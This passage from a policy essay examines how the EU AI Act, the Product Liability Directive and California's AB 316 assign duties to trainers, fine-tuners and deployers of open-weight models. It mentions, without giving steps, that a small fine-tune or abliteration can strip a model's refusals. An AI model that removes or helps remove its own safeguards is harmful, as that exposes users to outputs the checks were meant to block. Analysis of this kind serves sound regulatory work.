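Trainers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from giving documentation to downstream companies, preparing technical documentation for the authorities and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the licence must let people use, alter and share the model without monetisation, and that the weights, architecture and information on usage must be public. Exempt trainers must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

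The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and already provide transparency. Access to the weights does provide some transparency, because a fine-tuner can run any test it likes, which a customer of a closed model cannot. But the weights don't show what the trainer tested, or whether a separate filter was running during the tests. The exemption therefore removes a duty to inform in the handoffs where the trainer is least likely to know who the recipients are.

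It also affects one of the simplest safeguards for open weights, a download page that asks for an email address. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, collecting personal data in return for access counts as monetisation unless the purpose is strictly security and brings no commercial gain. A trainer that keeps addresses only to warn people about dangerous faults should have a good case for keeping the exemption, but could lose it by also using the addresses for marketing.

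The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category the Commission presumes a model falls into if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. This is the only part of the model rules that directly requires a trainer to work on safety.

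### One third of the original compute

Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat this as happening when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

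Composer 2 illustrates the rule. By Cursor's account, about a quarter of the total compute came from its base, Kimi K2.5, so the modification took three times as much compute as the base:

0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Composer 2 exceeds the one-third threshold ninefold, so Cursor would probably count as a model provider. However, the Commission limits such a provider's duties to the changes it made and the new training data it used. The AI Office could ask Cursor for documents on these, but Cursor's ordinary customers could not.

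Composer 2 might also exceed the threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Moonshot has reported about 32 billion active parameters and some 30 trillion tokens for K2.5, including the earlier training of its own base, which gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Cursor's ratio is right and the base's compute counts towards the total, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵. This is a rough estimate, and Cursor could argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify the presumption. But if the presumption held, Cursor would have to do adversarial testing, a kind of test missing from its technical report.

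Now take the fine-tuning that made Llama 3.1 comply with most harmful requests after 100 harmless examples. Suppose each example had 200 tokens and the model went through them five times, for a total of 100,000 tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion. The number of parameters is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the ratio is

100,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 / 150,000,000

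This is about one fifty-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration can work by editing the parameters directly, with no further training at all.

### Whether compute is the right measure

The Commission wants to protect small businesses. Its spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European companies modify existing models, and that a small modification should not burden them with every duty of a model provider. Compute is also easier to measure than risk, at least for a company that knows how much was used to train the original model. The duties mostly concern training data and documentation, so it makes some sense for them to depend on the amount of new training.

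Compute is a poor measure of safety, though. Cursor might exceed the threshold even if it preserved every safeguard in K2.5, and a hobbyist could remove them all in minutes while staying far below it.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying legal test is whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission decides case by case. In theory, then, a company whose tiny fine-tune makes a very powerful model dangerous could count as a provider. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold, so few fine-tuners will expect to become providers.

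A threshold low enough to cover the Llama example would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, so lowering it would not solve the problem. A better approach would be to keep the compute rule for the heavier paperwork and require anyone who publishes a derivative model to state whether they have repeated the original's safety tests, instead of leaving hosting platforms to ask.

The new ban on sexual images shows that EU legislators can write a rule about safeguards without basing it on compute. A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such images. The ban also applies if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. These measures can include refusal training, data cleaning and output filters. A trainer could therefore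 be in breach if its safeguards fail after a trivial change, but would have a defence if its model needs serious re-engineering to produce the images.

This test is harder to apply than a numerical threshold, and courts will have to decide what "significant" means. The regulation takes release strategy into account in its rules on correcting misuse, so it does not require an open-weight trainer to repair copies it cannot reach. Because the regulation applies to AI systems, it is not entirely clear whether it covers a small LoRA file that works only with a separate image generator. It much more clearly covers a website that offers a finished "undressing" app.

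### When responsibility moves downstream

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. In the version amended in July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The downstream companies in earlier cases lacked these things. In STPA terms, the company that gains control also receives the information it needs for an accurate process model.

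Under a large exception, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable up to a point, because otherwise any customer could force a supplier to support a use it had ruled out. But it also gives suppliers a reason to add a standard disclaimer to every product. A disclaimer under Article 25 might not stop an employer, just as EleutherAI's advice against unsupervised deployment did not stop Chai, but it would release the supplier from having to tell the employer what could go wrong.

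Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, even if the weights are free. It is hard to see how a trainer could make an agreement with thousands of companies that download its model anonymously. A licence might count as one, but standard licences include no commitment to help. The Omnibus made breaches of the duties to cooperate and to have an agreement punishable by fines, so the AI Office should, before December 2027, settle how such trainers can comply.

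### What a recruitment system's maker cannot find out

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined how a company could show that its system meets the high-risk rules when someone else supplies the model. They worked with the development and compliance teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example is a system that reads CVs, scores applicants against a job description and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final choice.

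The researchers turned the legal requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. These include which features of a CV the system treats as signs of a good employee, whether the company can see the whole computation, including the parts that a third party performs, and whether it has identified faults that a supplier's errors might cause. The company could answer some of the questions by experiment, such as by removing one detail from a CV and checking whether the score changes. It would depend on the trainer for answers to others.

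Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not guarantee the necessary information. Model providers must document the training process in detail and explain their main design choices, but only the authorities can demand this documentation. Downstream companies get the shorter list of information in Annex XII. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard documentation form, but largely keeps the same division between what authorities and downstream companies can see. The company that sells the recruitment system must prove that it complies, but the company that trained the model may withhold some of the evidence as a trade secret.

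The argument rests on the legal texts and one abstract system. The researchers did not ask trainers for the missing information to see how many would supply it, and they have not yet tested their questions on a working system. They show that a supplier can lawfully withhold information its customer needs, but not how often this happens. Open models would ease part of the problem, because the company could examine how the model reaches a score and repeat its tests after every change.

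Contracts could fill some of the gap. Punzi and colleagues refer to clauses written for public procurement with the Commission's support and to samples from the Society for Computers and Law, rather than drafting their own. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary terms, but it had not published any when they wrote. Judging from the earlier cases, a contract could usefully require the supplier to identify the exact model version, announce changes in advance, share the results of refusal tests, and report a security breach within a fixed number of days. A large bank might get these terms, but a small recruitment firm would probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

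### Who pays after a harm in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud.

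The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product, provided the product's maker agreed to include the component. If a faulty model led the pharmacy's assistant to recommend a lethal dose, the family could claim against the pharmacy chain and perhaps against a company that had supplied the model commercially. Neither company could use its terms of service to exclude the claim.

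Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others is liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen and creates or increases a hazard. A company that commercially fine-tunes a model on 100 examples and destroys its refusals might well meet this test, although the same work would barely count under the compute rule.

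The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The lone developer of the pharmacy model would therefore probably owe nothing, and the family would claim against the company that built the model into a commercial product. That gives companies a reason to test what they download. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights while selling access to the same model on its own servers.

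The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, and if the defendant refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A family could obtain test results that the pharmacy chain failed to get from its supplier, but only after someone had been hurt.

### California's AB 316 and the Garcia case

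California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty to test or share information, and it leaves other defences intact. An organisation that trained a model can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that whoever fine-tuned the model was mainly to blame.

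An American court has considered how far up the supply chain liability might extend. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI companion app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had previously worked. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

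The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if the part itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. The judge found that Garcia had plausibly alleged such participation, but at that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Google denied responsibility for the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

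The ruling does not bind other courts, but under its reasoning, a trainer that helps its customers build safer products may have participated in integration, while one that publishes its weights and has no contact with its customers has not. Moonshot's work with inference providers prevented failures, and it would be a pity if lawyers advised trainers against such help. Courts could avoid this by distinguishing suppliers that helped design the dangerous feature from those that gave advice on preventing harm.

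### What each role gains and what it still lacks

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting platforms to provide a way to report illegal content. A language model without refusals is not automatically illegal, so this requirement does little about most abliterated models. The table lists the European rules, including those that do not yet apply.

| Organisation | Duty | Information | Power |
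|---|---|---|---|
| Data curator | Few under the AI Act if it publishes data for free | Can learn from public summaries which trainers used its data | Cannot make a trainer stop using the data |
| Trainer | Documentation, unless exempt; safety work for the most powerful models | No general right to reports from downstream | None over copies already downloaded |
| Fine-tuner | Usually none under the model rules; possible liability if it supplies the model commercially | No clear right to the trainer's documents | Can retest and repair its own model |
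| Hosting platform | Must handle reports of illegal content | Receives those reports | Can remove a listing |
| Inference provider | Depends on its contract and on whether it counts as a provider or component maker | Gets documents only in some roles | Can stop serving a model |
| Deployer that builds its own product | Liability for defects; high-risk duties where they apply | Documents from trainers that are not exempt; written agreements later | Can refuse a supplier or withdraw the product |

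The rules place most of the duty on the organisations closest to the user, which also have the power to withdraw a product. They do less to get information to those organisations, and hardly anything to send it back upstream. When the high-risk rules start, deployers will have to tell a system's provider about serious incidents, but the organisation that trained the underlying model may not be told.

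### The case against heavier duties on open weights

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the business that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible. Making open-weight trainers responsible for whatever others do with their models could close some of the gaps described above, but the paper argues against placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party would be liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI services to businesses, funded the research, but dividing responsibility as the paper proposes does not obviously favour it, since a supplier with more knowledge and control would bear more responsibility.

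If an open-weight trainer were liable for every derivative, the only safe choice would be not to publish. Large companies could still sell access to closed models, but a group like EleutherAI would have to stop releasing its models. Researchers would lose models they can examine, and companies would lose the option of running a model on their own machines, where no supplier can change it without telling them. Heavy duties might also have little effect on trainers and uploaders outside the EU, whose files people in the EU could still download.

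These arguments are strong against liability for other people's modifications, but weaker against duties a trainer can fulfil before release. The EU could keep exempting small and non-commercial trainers from formal paperwork, and still require every trainer of a general-purpose model to publish a short list of known failures and the safety tests it ran.
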